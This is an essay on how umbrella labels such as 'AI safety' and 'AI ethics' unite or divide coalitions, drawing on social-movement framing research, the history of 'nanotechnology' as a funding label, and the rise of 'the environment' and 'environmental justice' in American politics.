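# How Umbrella Labels Unite or Split Coalitions Working on AI Harms

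## Labels, frames and coalitions

People who want to reduce the harm from artificial intelligence (AI) work under several names. "AI safety" means work on preventing AI systems from causing harm. In its older, narrower use, it mainly meant work on catastrophe and loss of human control. People in "AI ethics" deal with fairness, accountability, transparency and the social effects of systems already in use. Companies and governments often prefer "responsible AI", a label for all efforts to develop and use AI well. "Alignment" means making a system act on intended goals or values, though people dispute whose. Since 2026, some campaigners have used the name "pro-human AI". Much of the work would fit under two or three of these names.

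Yet people who all want AI restrained may refuse to work under the same label. For example, a law requiring developers to test their systems before release could draw support from both a civil rights lawyer whose clients were jailed because of faulty face recognition and a researcher who fears that a future system will escape human control. But the lawyer might not sign a letter headed "AI safety", and the researcher might think that "AI ethics" leaves out the largest danger. Their reluctance comes from a long quarrel between the people who work under those two labels.

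The name on the letter may not matter. The lawyer and the researcher might each lobby for the law anyway, but the wrong name might also drive away half of the law's supporters, or its funders. The sociology of social movements and research on broad terms such as "nanotechnology" in science policy both bear on this question, though neither began with AI.

### From a name to a frame

An umbrella label is a broad name under which groups with different concerns can work, raise money or make demands together. Each group is a constituency, a set of people or organisations with a shared concern, such as civil rights groups, unions or researchers on extinction risk. Constituencies form a coalition when they act together for a common demand while keeping their separate aims. The lawyer and the researcher could form one without a common label, or could share a label for years and never act together.

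Unlike a label, a frame is an account of what the problem is, who is to blame, what to do about it and why people should act. Sociologists took the word from Erving Goffman, whose *Frame Analysis* (1974) described the "schemata of interpretation" people use to make sense of events. Researchers who study social movements added that activists build frames on purpose, to win supporters, and do so while arguing with one another, with opponents and with the press.

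Knowing that a group is feminist is not enough to know what it will ask for, because groups that share a label can have different frames. *The Role of Ideas*, a teaching chapter on social movements, reproduces a scheme by the sociologists Ferree and Hess that divides feminists into four kinds. Career and liberal feminists both want free individuals, but career feminists expect to get there through personal transformation and liberal feminists through social and political change. Radical and socialist feminists both want new kinds of community, but radical feminists start from personal transformation and socialist feminists use political means.

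In *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (2000), the sociologists Benford and Snow reviewed some fifteen years of research and divided the building of a frame into three tasks. Diagnosis names the problem and assigns blame. The remedy, which they call "prognostic framing", proposes a solution and a plan for reaching it. Motive gives people who already agree a reason to act, since many people agree with a cause but do nothing for it.

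The movement against nuclear weapons in the 1980s shows why diagnosis needs both its parts, the problem and its cause. American peace groups agreed about the danger but disagreed, often bitterly, about what caused it. According to Benford and Snow's summary of Robert Benford's research on the movement, different groups blamed a general decline in morality, runaway technology, the defence industry, capitalism, an outdated system of rival states, the United States, the Soviet Union, or both countries. *The Role of Ideas* reports that organisations in the campaign for a weapons freeze in Austin, Texas, disagreed about whether to target underlying causes, such as the power of the arms industry, or the particular policies and politicians that drove the arms race.

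Groups are likely to find it harder to agree on who is to blame for a problem than to agree that it is alarming. A group that blames capitalism will not think a treaty is enough, and a group that blames Moscow will not join a march that blames Washington. Benford and Snow find some evidence that naming a cause narrows the range of remedies activists consider reasonable. Groups can also disagree about the remedy even when they agree on the cause. Opponents of the death penalty in the United States split into a wing that wanted to abolish it and a wing of litigators who tried to save their clients one by one. The two wings kept dealing with each other because each knew it needed the other.

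The disarmament activists had a different problem, which was that their reasons for acting undermined one another. They appealed to the severity and urgency of the threat, to how much ordinary people could do about it, and to duty. But the more they emphasized the severity and urgency of nuclear war, the less they believed that anything they did would help. They responded by emphasizing duty more, arguing that people ought to act whether or not it works.

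Sociologists call quarrels like these frame disputes. Activists may disagree about the diagnosis or the remedy, or they may agree on both but disagree about how to present the case so that the most people join. A fight over a name will often be of this last kind, at least on the surface. Benford found disputes throughout the movement in Austin. They shaped which organisations existed, how those organisations dealt with each other and how members saw themselves, and he judged that they both harmed and helped the movement. So a quarrel alone is weak evidence that a coalition is failing.

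### Fitting a frame to new allies

Activists who want more allies can adjust their frame in four ways, and only some of them call for a broader name.

Frame bridging links two compatible frames whose supporters had no connection before. In the late 1980s, West German activists campaigning against the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund linked their frame to those of peace, ecology, women's, neighbourhood and labour groups, none of which had to give up its own view of the world. Frame amplification embellishes or clarifies beliefs that the audience already holds. Benford and Snow give the example of white separatists who tried to shed the stigma of white supremacy by talking about "love", "pride" and "heritage preservation".

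Frame extension goes further than bridging because activists widen their own frame to include whatever they think possible allies care about. It is also the riskiest for a coalition. Studies of the disarmament movement and of reformers of Catholic worship both found that extension set off fights about ideological purity, efficiency and turf. Leaders do not always control extension. In the American labour movement between 1866 and 1886, members sometimes extended the frame themselves, and the leaders disliked the result. The fourth way, transformation, replaces an old understanding with a new one. A Black feminist collective did this when it used crime statistics and social science to attack common myths about rape.

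A few frames, known as master frames, are broad enough for several movements to use. Rights and justice are familiar examples. The breadth of a master frame affects who can join a coalition under it. In Chile, the left's master frame of the 1950s and 1960s concerned the working class and had no place for feminism. After the dictatorship suppressed that frame, opponents of the regime in the 1980s took up "return to democracy", which allowed women to organise as feminists alongside everyone else. The phrase was not the only reason, because the dictatorship had also given very different people a common enemy.

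### How umbrella terms harden

The sociology of movements is mostly about persuasion. Rip and Voß (2013), in *Umbrella Terms as Mediators in the Governance of emerging Science and Technology*, are a better guide to what happens once money and offices are attached to a name. In their account, an umbrella term begins as a fragile proposal that several separate research areas belong together and jointly answer some public concern. Scientists use the proposal to sell their research, while officials look for fields they can justify funding. When the two sides settle on the same phrase, programmes, centres, journals and degrees follow, and people argue throughout about what the term covers. After that, researchers in the field can avoid the term only at a disadvantage, if at all, and funders begin to ask for the results they were promised under it.

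Nanotechnology grew from a little-used word into a label for funding programmes, institutes and journals. In the 1990s, many scientists who worked at that scale were content to call their work materials science or supramolecular chemistry. The inventors of the scanning tunnelling microscope, who shared the 1986 Nobel Prize in Physics, described their work as surface science, though the microscope now features in histories of nanotechnology. In 1997 Mihail Roco, who advised the US National Science Foundation, called a meeting to bring scattered activities together. A working group of government agencies followed, and early in 2000 President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, with talk of a third industrial revolution. Other countries compared their spending with the American figures and argued that they must not fall behind. Institutes changed their names, and publishers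 had launched 165 "nano" journals by 2010, up from 18 by 1998.

Major innovations were slow to arrive, venture capitalists began to withdraw, and by the late 2000s politicians wanted value for money. In the Netherlands, a research consortium that ran from 2003 had described its themes as basic research with some possible applications. Its successor had to tie much of its work to energy, water, health and food, and came under political pressure to spend 15% of its budget on research connected with risks. The word had first given scientists room to follow their own interests, but officials later used it to hold them to account.

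Sustainability research has a more ambitious public purpose but a weaker institutional form. The World Commission on Environment and Development presented "sustainable development" in 1987, hoping to reconcile environmentalists with industry and rich countries with poor ones, and by the end of the 1990s the term was a global buzzword. But no single name for the corresponding science became standard. The competing names included "global change research", "earth system science" and, from 2001, "sustainability science", each with its own networks and sponsors. The field's gains included a journal in 2006 and centres in Japan, Stockholm and Potsdam. In 2012 funders and scientific bodies launched a joint ten-year programme called "Future Earth – research for global sustainability", a title that combined several of the rival terms.

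Rip and Voß treat the two cases as the same process at different phases. They may be right, but their own material suggests a simpler explanation for much of the difference. Governments that fund nanotechnology hope to win markets for their own countries, whereas sustainability research benefits the whole world, so each government would rather that others paid for it. Sustainability research might have had the same trouble even under a single perfect name.

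### What a label can do

Umbrella labels can plausibly do six things, some of which a coalition will welcome and some not.

The most obvious effect of a label is on recruitment. People join when they recognise their own concern under the name, so a name that covers more problems should draw in more kinds of people. The sociologists Gerhards and Rucht proposed this hypothesis after comparing two West German campaigns, but they added that it holds only if people find the connection between the problems plausible. That condition matters a great deal for AI, because biased hiring software and a machine that disobeys its makers may look like two cases of one problem or like separate subjects that both happen to involve computers. The legal scholar James Boyle has argued that "the environment" was once an invented label of this kind, connecting problems that had seemed separate.

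A label also lets groups pool resources, because a funder can pay for many things with one decision. The American nanotechnology initiative brought together ministries and agencies not known for collaborating. A strong promise can even keep investment going after projects fail. When projects for the 1990s "information superhighway" failed, government agencies and cities blamed local circumstances and invested in more of them. But groups that share a label also share its reputation. Public debate about the risks of "nanotechnology" lumped very different materials together, and the European Commission responded by using the plural, "nanotechnologies".

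Umbrella labels help groups gain access to policymakers mostly because they are convenient for officials. An official can put "the ageing society" into a speech or a budget line without discussing pensions, frailty and dementia separately, and the British research councils built a £486 million programme around ageing. Once the phrase is in the budget, anyone who can claim to speak for it has a reason to take part in policy discussions. It helps if the right people make that claim. Disarmament groups featured former members of the defence establishment, such as Admiral Eugene Carroll and Daniel Ellsberg, at rallies and press conferences.

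A label's value also gives people a reason to exclude others from using it. Eric Drexler had promoted nanotechnology since 1986 as "molecular manufacturing", and his meetings inspired scientists who later turned against the idea, among them the chemist Richard Smalley. After the American initiative made the word respectable and well funded, the people who now controlled it had to settle who could use it, and they began calling Drexler's programme science fiction. Drexler replied that their nanotechnology was superficial and his was the real kind. He had done more than most to make the word famous, but Rip and Voß record that he lost the dispute.

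When money goes to work with a certain label, people will apply that label to work they were already doing, which dilutes it at the edges. Rip and Voß describe a grey zone in sustainability research between dedicated efforts and projects that scientists relabelled only to qualify for funds. With enough relabelling, funders and voters can no longer tell from the label what kind of work it covers.

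A label is captured when control over its meaning changes hands. This requires an open definition and a party with the means to fill it in, usually a funder, a company or a government. Capture is an easy charge to make against any label that industry likes, but sponsorship alone does not prove it. Veolia has paid for a journal that reviews research across disciplines, and corporate sponsors have used the term "sustainability science" in organising their relations with researchers. Proving capture would require evidence that such sponsors changed what counts as sustainable.

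A coalition may have reason to leave its label loosely defined. In *Frames and Their Consequences* (2006), a review of the framing literature, sociologists Francesca Polletta and M. Kai Ho argue that ambiguity can persuade better than clarity. People who would disagree over a definition can all support a loose phrase because each can interpret it in their own way. Scholars of rhetoric use the word "ideograph" for terms like "the people" that sound appealing but have a vague meaning, and Rip and Voß count "sustainable development" among them. But a coalition cannot easily keep its label open enough to attract reluctant allies without also leaving room for relabelling and capture.

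### Does framing explain anything?

Benford (1997), one of the founders of framing research, made an important criticism of the field in *An Insider's Critique of the Social Movement Framing Perspective*. He complained that researchers typically pick a movement that succeeded, look up what its activists had been saying, and conclude that the words caused the success. Few researchers studied campaigns whose framing failed. Without those cases for comparison, the claim that a frame worked because it resonated is nearly circular.

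Benford also complained that researchers had catalogued an enormous number of frames, from the "killer drunk" frame to the "feuding neighbors" frame, but had learned little about how people make or change them. Because researchers relied on newspapers, movement documents and interviews with leading activists, they mostly learned what leaders thought. He said they also left out emotion and wrote as if movements, rather than people, spoke and acted. The bias towards leaders is a particular danger in the study of labels, because the people who run a field's institutes and write its manifestos care most about its name, while the members may hardly notice it.

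A separate objection is that framing research neglects power and money. The best evidence for it is Valocchi's study of the American civil rights movement, which settled on a frame of rights and integration after internal battles. That frame won because of who controlled important sources of funding, which organisation political elites favoured, and which organisations they repressed, rather than because it resonated most deeply.

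The replies to these criticisms vary in strength. In *Clarifying the Relationship between Framing and Ideology*, Snow and Benford suggest that scholars took up the idea so quickly because older theories had little to offer on how activists interpret their situation. That explains the idea's popularity but doesn't show that frames have effects. Research by Cress and Snow better answers the charge of circularity. They compared 15 organisations of homeless people in eight American cities and found six combinations of conditions that led to results. A well-developed diagnosis or remedy was the most common condition, and no other appeared in more than three of the six. By their standard, a group that complained of shelter conditions and called on the service providers to fix them had a better frame than one that complained of homelessness and blamed "the government". Fifteen organisations is a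 small sample, and Benford and Snow themselves say that one such study hardly settles the matter. The finding also fits poorly with the praise of ambiguity. Perhaps vagueness helps a group gather people while precision helps it get something out of an official, in which case a broad label would work well with a narrow demand.

Some research has also looked at frames that failed. Feminist appeals made little headway among Czech women in the 1990s. The sociologist Alena Heitlinger traced this to their experience under communism, when an unpopular regime imposed paid work on them in the name of equality and left them with the housework as well. For many of them, the word "equality" already had a bad meaning, which better presentation could not have changed quickly.

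Benford concedes most of the point about money and power, and holds that explanations from structure and from meaning can complement each other. This seems right but incomplete. Valocchi's evidence concerns why activists ended up with the rights frame, and leaves open how the frame later affected the courts or white voters, for instance. A label adopted because of money may still have effects of its own. But the same money may also produce those later results directly, which can lead researchers to credit the label for them.

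Judging a label's influence therefore means asking what would have happened under another name, with the same interests, money and events. The order of events helps answer this. Switzerland was funding nanoscale research by 1994, and Germany and Sweden by 1996, all before the American initiative, so much of the research would probably have gone ahead without the umbrella label. There is a stronger case that the label influenced the race between governments and the wave of renamed institutes, both of which came afterwards. Comparing places also helps. A study of protests against waste incinerators concluded that the early choice to campaign for recycling, and not only against a nearby plant, may have mattered more to the outcome than the town's wealth, its degree of organisation or the size of the plant.

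Organisers sometimes change their own wording partway through a campaign, which is the closest politics usually comes to an experiment. In California, campaigners for a freeze on nuclear weapons first drafted a ballot measure that would also have moved money from weapons programmes to "human needs". Polls showed it losing, so the organisers cut it back to the weapons alone, and it passed, according to *The Role of Ideas*. The result doesn't show that the narrower frame won the vote, because the organisers had changed what voters would get as well as how the measure sounded. Isolating the effect of a name would require keeping the demand fixed and changing only the name.

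## "The environment" as one name for separate causes

Americans had campaigned for forests, birds, clean rivers and breathable city air for decades before "the environment" became a common name for all of them in the late 1960s. By the end of 1972 the United States had a national environmental policy, a new agency to enforce pollution rules, and strict laws on air and water. An oil spill, rising incomes and a contest for the presidency came in the same few years, so it is hard to tell how much the shared name helped the campaigners unite and win these laws. Some of them had also won laws before they had the name.

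### Separate causes and their quarrels

In the early twentieth century, conservation often meant managed use. Progressive reformers wanted trained officials to run the national forests and other public resources for the general benefit. In *The Politics of Nature*, a history of the ideas behind American environmental law, Purdy (2010) also describes the Sierra Club, whose members had a Romantic love of spectacular landscapes. Hunters and anglers had their own reasons for conservation, and birdwatchers had the Audubon Society. MacDonald (1998), a geophysicist who served in the Nixon administration, writes in *Environment* that wealthy Republicans in Theodore Roosevelt's day wanted to preserve nature so that the upper classes could hunt and fish in it, and hardly thought about what industrial pollution did to workers.

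People who loved wild places also disagreed among themselves. John Muir, the Sierra Club's most famous writer, had promised his readers both solitude and easy access by road and rail. By the 1920s cars had made it hard to have both. The National Park Service generally welcomed new roads because more visitors meant larger budgets. In 1935 opponents of the roads founded the Wilderness Society to keep some public land free of them. Bob Marshall, one of the founders, had already conceded that most Americans did not want to hike for days through empty country, and a forestry professor at Berkeley later accused wilderness advocates of "snobbery". By 1948 the ecologist Aldo Leopold had lost patience with defending nature as useful, the only defence that managers of public land recognised.

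The people who fought pollution in cities and factory towns had little to do with any of this. Los Angeles set up the country's first air pollution control district in 1947 because of its smog. The next year, industrial fumes trapped over Donora, Pennsylvania, killed 20 people and put 600 in hospital. By the late 1950s the League of Women Voters was pressing for a national clean water law. Pesticides became a public issue with *Silent Spring* (1962), in which the biologist Rachel Carson described the disappearance of songbirds. Manufacturers responded by attacking her personally.

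Groups with separate causes could still form coalitions. In 1956 Senator Hubert Humphrey introduced a bill to protect wilderness, based on a proposal by Howard Zahniser of the Wilderness Society, and brought in the Sierra Club, the National Wildlife Federation, the National Parks Association and others. Congress passed a version in 1964, and by 2010 the law covered about 107 million acres. These groups could agree on a demand without a broader name than "wilderness". But the ones Purdy lists all worked on land and wildlife, so we can't infer from their success whether hikers would have joined forces with people breathing smog.

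### How the word spread

In 1950, according to MacDonald, Americans who used the word "environment" at all meant the conditions in someone's home or workplace. Historians disagree about when the modern meaning began. In their book on the history of the idea, Paul Warde, Libby Robin and Sverker Sörlin choose 1948, when two United Nations conferences and several influential works treated soil erosion, overfishing, population growth and industrial waste as connected problems. In *A Planet-Changing Idea* (2019), a review of the book for *Issues in Science and Technology*, Deborah Poskanzer says she thinks this is too early. According to her, the writers of 1948 still used the word in its limited sense, and "the environment" became a name for the whole planet's web of life only around 1960, in studies of nuclear fallout and in Carson's articles. On either date, specialists had the idea well before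 most voters did.

In 1963 the political scientist Lynton Caldwell tried to bring the term "environment" into government with an article asking whether it could become a subject of public policy in its own right. At the time, people spoke of "pollution control", "natural beauty" or "the new conservation movement". *Lynton Keith Caldwell (1913–2006)* (2007), a survey of his career, quotes his complaint that fragmented policies had brought waste and confusion. He thought the exact definition of "environment" hardly mattered, "provided it is defined comprehensively". In the same year President Kennedy began a tour to draw attention to damaged air, land and water, under the older name of conservation. The tour attracted so little coverage that politicians dropped the effort.

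News magazines help date the wider change more closely. In 1968 *Time* described an "ecological crisis" that ranged, in a phrase Purdy quotes, "from the lowly litterbug to the lunacy of nuclear proliferation". Yet its writers still called people who cared about such things "conservationists" in a February 1969 story, excerpted by the Nixon Foundation in *The Great Conservationists* (2010). Later that year, just after astronauts returned from the moon, *Time* opened an "Environment" section and promised to cover DDT, radioactive waste, noise, ugly cities and vanishing birds. Its editors later explained that the subject had become too important to fit within other sections. On January 26, 1970, *Newsweek* published "The Ravaged Environment". The Henry Ford's catalogue entry, *Newsweek Magazine for January 26, 1970*, lists that issue as the first by a news magazine devoted to the problem.

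A regular section matters for agenda-setting, the process by which some problems get public and government attention and others do not. An editor with a page to fill every week has a reason to look for stories about dead fish, and no longer has to decide whether they belong under science or business. It is harder to say whether the magazines spread the term or just followed their readers in using it. The Sierra Club seems to have followed, since Purdy writes that it moved from its traditional focus on public lands to the wider cause in 1970, when the larger change was already under way.

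### What the word added

Purdy argues that people had to name the environment, "and in some measure" invent it, before they could think of it as endangered. Early Sierra Club members found factories ugly and mountains beautiful but did not think of them as parts of one thing. The term "the environment" came with a causal explanation that connected them.

In a July 1970 message to Congress, reproduced in the EPA's *Reorganization Plan No. 3 of 1970* (1970), President Nixon argued that officials had to treat the environment as "a single, interrelated system" to control pollution. He noted that a single factory may put smoke into the air, solid waste on the land and chemicals into a river. Cleaning the smoke may produce more solid waste, which then pollutes land or water, and cleaning the liquid waste may leave something to bury. Pesticides and radiation turn up in air, water and soil. An apparent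 success for someone who worked only on city air might therefore have polluted a river that other people used.

Others told a much broader story. Purdy finds several new claims in newspapers, magazines and speeches from around 1970: that pollution threatened human survival, that industrial society was poisoning itself, that mistaken values were the cause, and that ecology could teach people better ones. In 1970 the *Sierra Club Bulletin* ran a fable that blamed Americans' love of technology for both their own foul air and the destruction of Vietnam. Hikers and opponents of the war could use this master frame equally easily. Students at the University of Michigan also linked the two causes in 1969, when they sold buttons that changed the anti-war slogan "Give Peace a Chance" to "Give Earth a Chance". Rome (2003), in *Give Earth a Chance*, reports that the new slogan was everywhere by the following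 spring.

The word "environment" left open who was to blame. Writers at *Time* blamed a belief in endless growth, while Nixon (1970), in *Special Message to the Congress on Environmental Quality*, told legislators that the fight against pollution was "not a search for villains". In 1970 a radical student and a Republican president could both be for the environment while disagreeing about nearly all the underlying issues, whereas the peace groups of the 1980s fought bitterly over blame. That openness also had drawbacks. Purdy suggests that many people adopted the radical criticism in name without changing how they lived, and a *New York Times* editorial of the time quoted an organiser who called the environment a "nice, good middle-class issue". Critics later charged that the label had left out poor and minority communities.

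### Boyle's hunters and birdwatchers

In *A Politics of Intellectual Property*, the legal scholar Boyle (1997) turned this history into a general argument about coalitions. He begins with the 1950s, when hunters, birdwatchers and park supporters all cared about what we now call environmental issues, but saw no common interest and sometimes saw one another as opponents. Each group was weak alone. A developer who wanted to drain a wetland could point to definite profits, while the losses were spread thinly over many people. Somebody defending "my lake" looked like one more private interest.

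According to Boyle, two academic ideas brought these separate causes together. Ecology showed how living systems depend on one another, so a hunter who saves a wetland for its ducks also prevents erosion and keeps water clean for people who don't hunt. Welfare economics explained why the damage would continue, since a polluter's prices leave out the harm to everyone else. Together, these ideas gave people a reason to think they had a stake in a lake they had never seen. In Boyle's account, the movement invented the concept of the environment so that hunters, birdwatchers, farmers and consumers could discover that they were all environmentalists.

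Boyle thinks the name "the environment" partly created the shared interest, which is a stronger claim than saying that a good name advertises interests people already share. Purdy similarly thinks that political argument changes what people want as well as how they pursue it. Boyle's claim is plausible, but he illustrates it with an imagined duck hunter and offers no evidence about what actual hunters came to believe. He also mentions other causes. People in Denver wanted to see the mountains again, and a yellow discharge flowing into a blue river looked far worse once families had colour television. The movement also drew on hikers, campers and birdwatchers who already cared about nature.

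Boyle wanted critics of copyright and patent law to do the same thing with "the public domain", the body of ideas and works that nobody owns. His possible allies included librarians, parodists, biographers, start-up software engineers and biotechnology researchers. They faced film studios and record companies that stood to gain a lot from longer and stronger rights, while each reader or student lost only a little. When the Clinton administration published a plan for copyright on the internet, reporters called the software, recording and publishing lobbies for comment, because they didn't know who would be on the other side. Boyle remarked that they would have known to call the Sierra Club about an environmental question.

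Eleven years later Boyle looked back on the proposal in the book chapter *An Environmentalism for Information*. In 1997 only librarians and a few academics had spoken up for the public domain. By 2008 there were university centres, legal clinics, lobbying groups such as Public Knowledge in Washington and the Open Rights Group in Britain, and an international Access to Knowledge movement that linked cheaper medicines to copyright reform. Creative Commons offered licences that let authors share their work freely. He credits the idea of the public domain with holding these groups together.

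In *Eldred v. Ashcroft* (2003), the Supreme Court upheld an act of Congress that had added twenty years to existing copyrights. Editors at the *New York Times* deplored the decision, though Boyle noticed that they were unsure whether to write "public domain" with or without "the". By 2008 the label had at most helped people organise, and it had not stopped the expansion of copyright. Even the organising has other explanations. Libraries, teachers, writers and online service providers had formed a coalition against the Clinton plan before Boyle's article appeared, and the spread of the Web made copyright relevant to people who had never thought about it. The cause also lacked a visible disaster, such as a burning river, that television could show.

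### One category in law

The environment had more success in Washington, and Caldwell's idea contributed directly. In 1968 he wrote a report on a national environmental policy for Senator Henry Jackson's committee. Testifying before the committee in April 1969, he warned that a statement of good intentions would achieve little and asked for an "action-forcing" provision. The National Environmental Policy Act, which Nixon signed on January 1, 1970, includes such a provision. It requires federal agencies to write an environmental impact statement before taking any major action that would significantly affect the environment. The statement must draw on the natural and social sciences and on comments from other agencies, local governments and the public.

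The impact statement depends on the single category more than anything else in these laws does. Congress could have told road builders to protect birds in one act and rivers in another. A single statement on every kind of damage makes sense only if officials believe that the kinds belong together, and Caldwell had written his 1963 article to persuade them of that. In 1972 alone, agencies issued about 2,000 draft, revised, supplemental and final statements. A significant share of all statements have ended up in court, where judges often sided with the challengers, though hardly ever when the government cited national security.

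The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) came next. In July 1970 Nixon proposed to combine programmes on water from the Department of the Interior, on air and solid waste from the health department, on pesticides from the Department of Agriculture and on radiation from the Atomic Energy Commission. The agency's own history, *An Agency For The Environment*, counts pieces of three departments, three bureaus and three administrations among its parts. Nixon justified the merger partly on the grounds that the environment was an interrelated system. He also argued that a department with its own mission could not judge fairly when it set rules for others, which would have been a reason to create a new agency under almost any name. MacDonald, who helped plan the agency, gives the example of pesticides, where officials in the Department of Agriculture had been promoting the chemicals they regulated.

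The EPA also covered much less than the label did, because Nixon confined it to pollution. Wildlife, parks, land use and population growth came under the Council on Environmental Quality, a small group of presidential advisers that coordinated policy but did not enforce rules. An agency called "Pollution Control" could have done nearly everything the EPA was set up to do, and a hunter who had joined the coalition to protect wetlands got rather little from the EPA.

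Congress still divided pollution by where it ended up, passing a Clean Air Act in 1970 and a Clean Water Act in 1972. The new way of thinking shows more clearly in how strict the two acts were. The Clean Air Act required the EPA to set national limits for six major pollutants according to public health, without weighing the cost. The Clean Water Act set goals of making rivers and lakes fit for fishing and swimming by 1983 and ending all water pollution by 1985. Senator Edmund Muskie, the leading sponsor, told the Senate that man was "an endangered species". The drafters knew that they could not yet reach the acts' goals, but they argued that easy targets would discourage invention and that the country was making a commitment whose cost nobody could calculate in advance.

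Senator William Proxmire proposed charging factories in proportion to the waste they discharged. This was the standard remedy of welfare economics, one of the two ideas Boyle thinks built the movement, and the Senate voted it down. The bill's sponsors said the harm from each unit of pollution was too hard to measure, and Muskie added that nobody should have the option of polluting for a fee. Economics may have helped people understand the problem, but the law followed a moral argument about nature and survival. Purdy's evidence for this comes largely from speeches, and senators choose their words for the public. Still, the same senators chose strict and expensive rules when milder ones were available, which suggests they meant some of what they said.

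### What would have happened anyway

Disasters are the most obvious rival explanation. On January 29, 1969, an offshore oil well blew out near Santa Barbara, California. It spilled some 200,000 gallons of crude oil over eleven days, and television crews from Los Angeles filmed the dying seabirds. MacDonald dates the environment's rise to the centre of American politics from this event. That June, the Cuyahoga River in Cleveland caught fire, with flames that American Heritage describes as five stories high.

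Disasters can produce laws without an umbrella label. After a fog full of coal smoke killed between 4,000 and 7,000 people in London in 1952, Parliament passed a Clean Air Act in 1956, when few people used "the environment" in its present sense. But Donora had led to little beyond an appeal from President Truman and, in 1955, a federal research programme. MacDonald thinks television made the difference in 1969. The label may also have helped, by letting viewers see an oil spill in California as one case of a problem that affected them too. Television and the label arrived so close together that their effects are hard to separate.

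Prosperity explains less about the timing. Americans who had become comfortable after the war were less willing to accept pollution in return for progress. Rome points out that this explains why an environmental movement arose sometime after 1945, but not why it arose in the 1960s. His figures also show that concern was growing well before the word became popular. Sierra Club membership doubled in the 1950s, doubled again between 1960 and 1965, and then tripled by 1970. Magazine coverage of environmental issues rose by more than 300 percent between the late 1950s and the late 1960s.

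Rome's history also suggests that the problems could have been grouped under a different heading. In the late 1950s the economist John Kenneth Galbraith and the historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr. argued that Americans were rich in private goods and poor in public ones, and politicians took up the theme. They listed polluted streams alongside crowded schools, slums and a shortage of hospital beds. A coalition for better public services might have united clean water advocates with teachers and city dwellers and had less room for hunters. It might also have been more partisan, because it would have argued for higher public spending.

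Competition for votes is the best rival explanation for the laws themselves. Humphrey took up pollution in the last weeks of his 1968 presidential campaign and gained on Nixon in California. Jackson and Muskie, who led the push for legislation, were both possible opponents for Nixon in 1972. Nixon was no environmentalist, by MacDonald's account, but he wanted to take the issue away from the Democrats, so he signed the policy act against the advice of leading Republicans. He later lost interest, and Congress had to pass the Clean Water Act over his veto. A label cannot explain that rivalry, but it may have increased the number of votes at stake, because a candidate who was "for the environment" could appeal at once to hikers, mothers worried about pesticides and commuters in Los Angeles.

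The order of events fits poorly with Boyle's account, in which the name creates a coalition that then wins the laws. Senator Gaylord Nelson announced a national teach-in in September 1969, borrowing the method from opponents of the war, and some 20 million people took part in what became Earth Day on April 22, 1970. By then the policy act had been law for almost four months. MacDonald says that activist groups were too new to have produced it, and Purdy finds that Congress was somewhat ahead of any organised public. Earth Day may well have helped establish the EPA and pass the Clean Air Act. But at first the single category seems to have been most useful to a professor, a few senators and a president looking for an issue, much as officials adopted "nanotechnology" before most of the scientists did.

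The groups came together more visibly afterwards. Young lawyers founded the Natural Resources Defense Council early in 1970 and began suing to stop harmful projects, alongside the Environmental Defense Fund, which four scientists had started in 1967 out of concern about DDT. The Sierra Club, the Audubon Society and the National Wildlife Federation joined them in the courts. Officials had less reason to remain satisfied with such a broad term. The Wilson Center essay *Unpackaging the Environment* argues that "the environment" has become too broad to guide specific government actions, and that a name that draws attention to a problem can make it harder to solve.

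## "Environmental justice" and the division of the environmental label

Some Americans felt left out by the label "the environment" almost as soon as it caught on. In 1970 a student environmental group at San Jose State College in California bought a new car for $2,500 and buried it for Earth Week. Black students picketed the event because they thought the money should have gone to relieving poverty. In the following months the Sierra Club asked its members whether it should take up social justice, and only 15% were strongly in favour, according to Pearson's *Green Groups Still Mostly White, Diversity Study Finds*. By 1990 people who lived near landfills, refineries and uranium mines were organising under their own name, "environmental justice". Some of them were as angry with the large environmental groups as with the polluters.

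### From Warren County to a national movement

In 1982 North Carolina was preparing to bury soil contaminated with PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, in Warren County, which was poor and mostly Black. Residents believed the state had chosen the site because of race. They called in Black civil rights leaders and organised a protest. The state still built the landfill, but the encyclopedia article *Environmental Equity* calls the protest a landmark and notes that many other Black, Hispanic and Native American communities have since joined the movement.

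People in Warren County had suspected a pattern at one site, and researchers soon found a similar one elsewhere. In 1983 federal auditors linked race and class to living near toxic waste. *Toxic Wastes and Race*, a national study published in 1987 by the United Church of Christ's Commission for Racial Justice, claimed that race was the best predictor of who lived near a hazardous waste site. It called the pattern "racism" and "toxic injustice". In *Race, Class, Gender, and American Environmentalism* (2002), the sociologist Dorceta Taylor considers it the first study to effectively bridge the frames of race relations and the environment. She compares its effect on people of colour to that of *Silent Spring* on the white middle class. After 1987, someone who had spent years fighting discrimination could oppose a landfill without first learning to care about wilderness.

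Taylor also offers an explanation for the pattern. White middle-class neighbourhoods used zoning rules and lawsuits to keep dumps and factories out. By the 1980s white working-class communities were organising too, so companies turned to the places they thought least able to resist, where most residents were people of colour. If she is right, some victories for clean air and water only moved the pollution to other communities.

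But the 1987 study showed who lived near the waste, not how they came to live there. Companies may have chosen Black neighbourhoods, or they may have bought cheap land where poor people could also afford to live. The introduction to *Race, Waste, and Class*, a collection of papers, cites scholars who disagree about whether racism or the market was responsible. The collection's contributors reject deliberate intent as the main test of racism, because discrimination in housing and jobs already limits where people can live. This is reasonable, but it makes the charge of racism harder to prove to someone who thinks racism requires intent.

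### The letter to the ten large groups

Richard Moore directed the SouthWest Organizing Project in Albuquerque, New Mexico, which had spent the 1980s registering voters and organising in polluted neighbourhoods. When he asked the organisers of Earth Day to include his group, they told him that its issues were not relevant. High Country News reported twenty years later that those issues included contaminated groundwater, uranium mining, the smell of sewage plants and sheep grazing. Nixon's description of the environment in 1970 would have covered most of them, but the Earth Day organisers decided which issues counted as environmental.

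In March 1990 Moore and about a hundred community, church and arts leaders wrote to the heads of the "Group of Ten", national organisations that often claimed to speak for everyone. "Your organizations play an equal role in the disruption of our communities," the Southwest Organizing Project (1990) told them. The signers complained that the Sierra Club and the Wilderness Society had supported a national monument that took in 13,000 acres that the Pueblo of Acoma considered ancestral land. They also complained that the Nature Conservancy, the Audubon Society and others had opposed sheep grazing by a successful Chicano enterprise in one of the poorest parts of the country, and that members of the Group of Ten accepted money from companies such as Exxon, Dow Chemical and Waste Management.

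The signers asked the groups to stop operating in communities of colour within 60 days, until leaders from those communities made up 35–40% of their staff. They also called people of colour "endangered species", the phrase Senator Muskie had used for mankind. Three weeks later, according to the history of the Southwest Network for Environmental & Economic Justice, Moore's group held a regional meeting of activists of colour "for Environmental Justice". The signers were therefore building their own coalition while they waited for answers.

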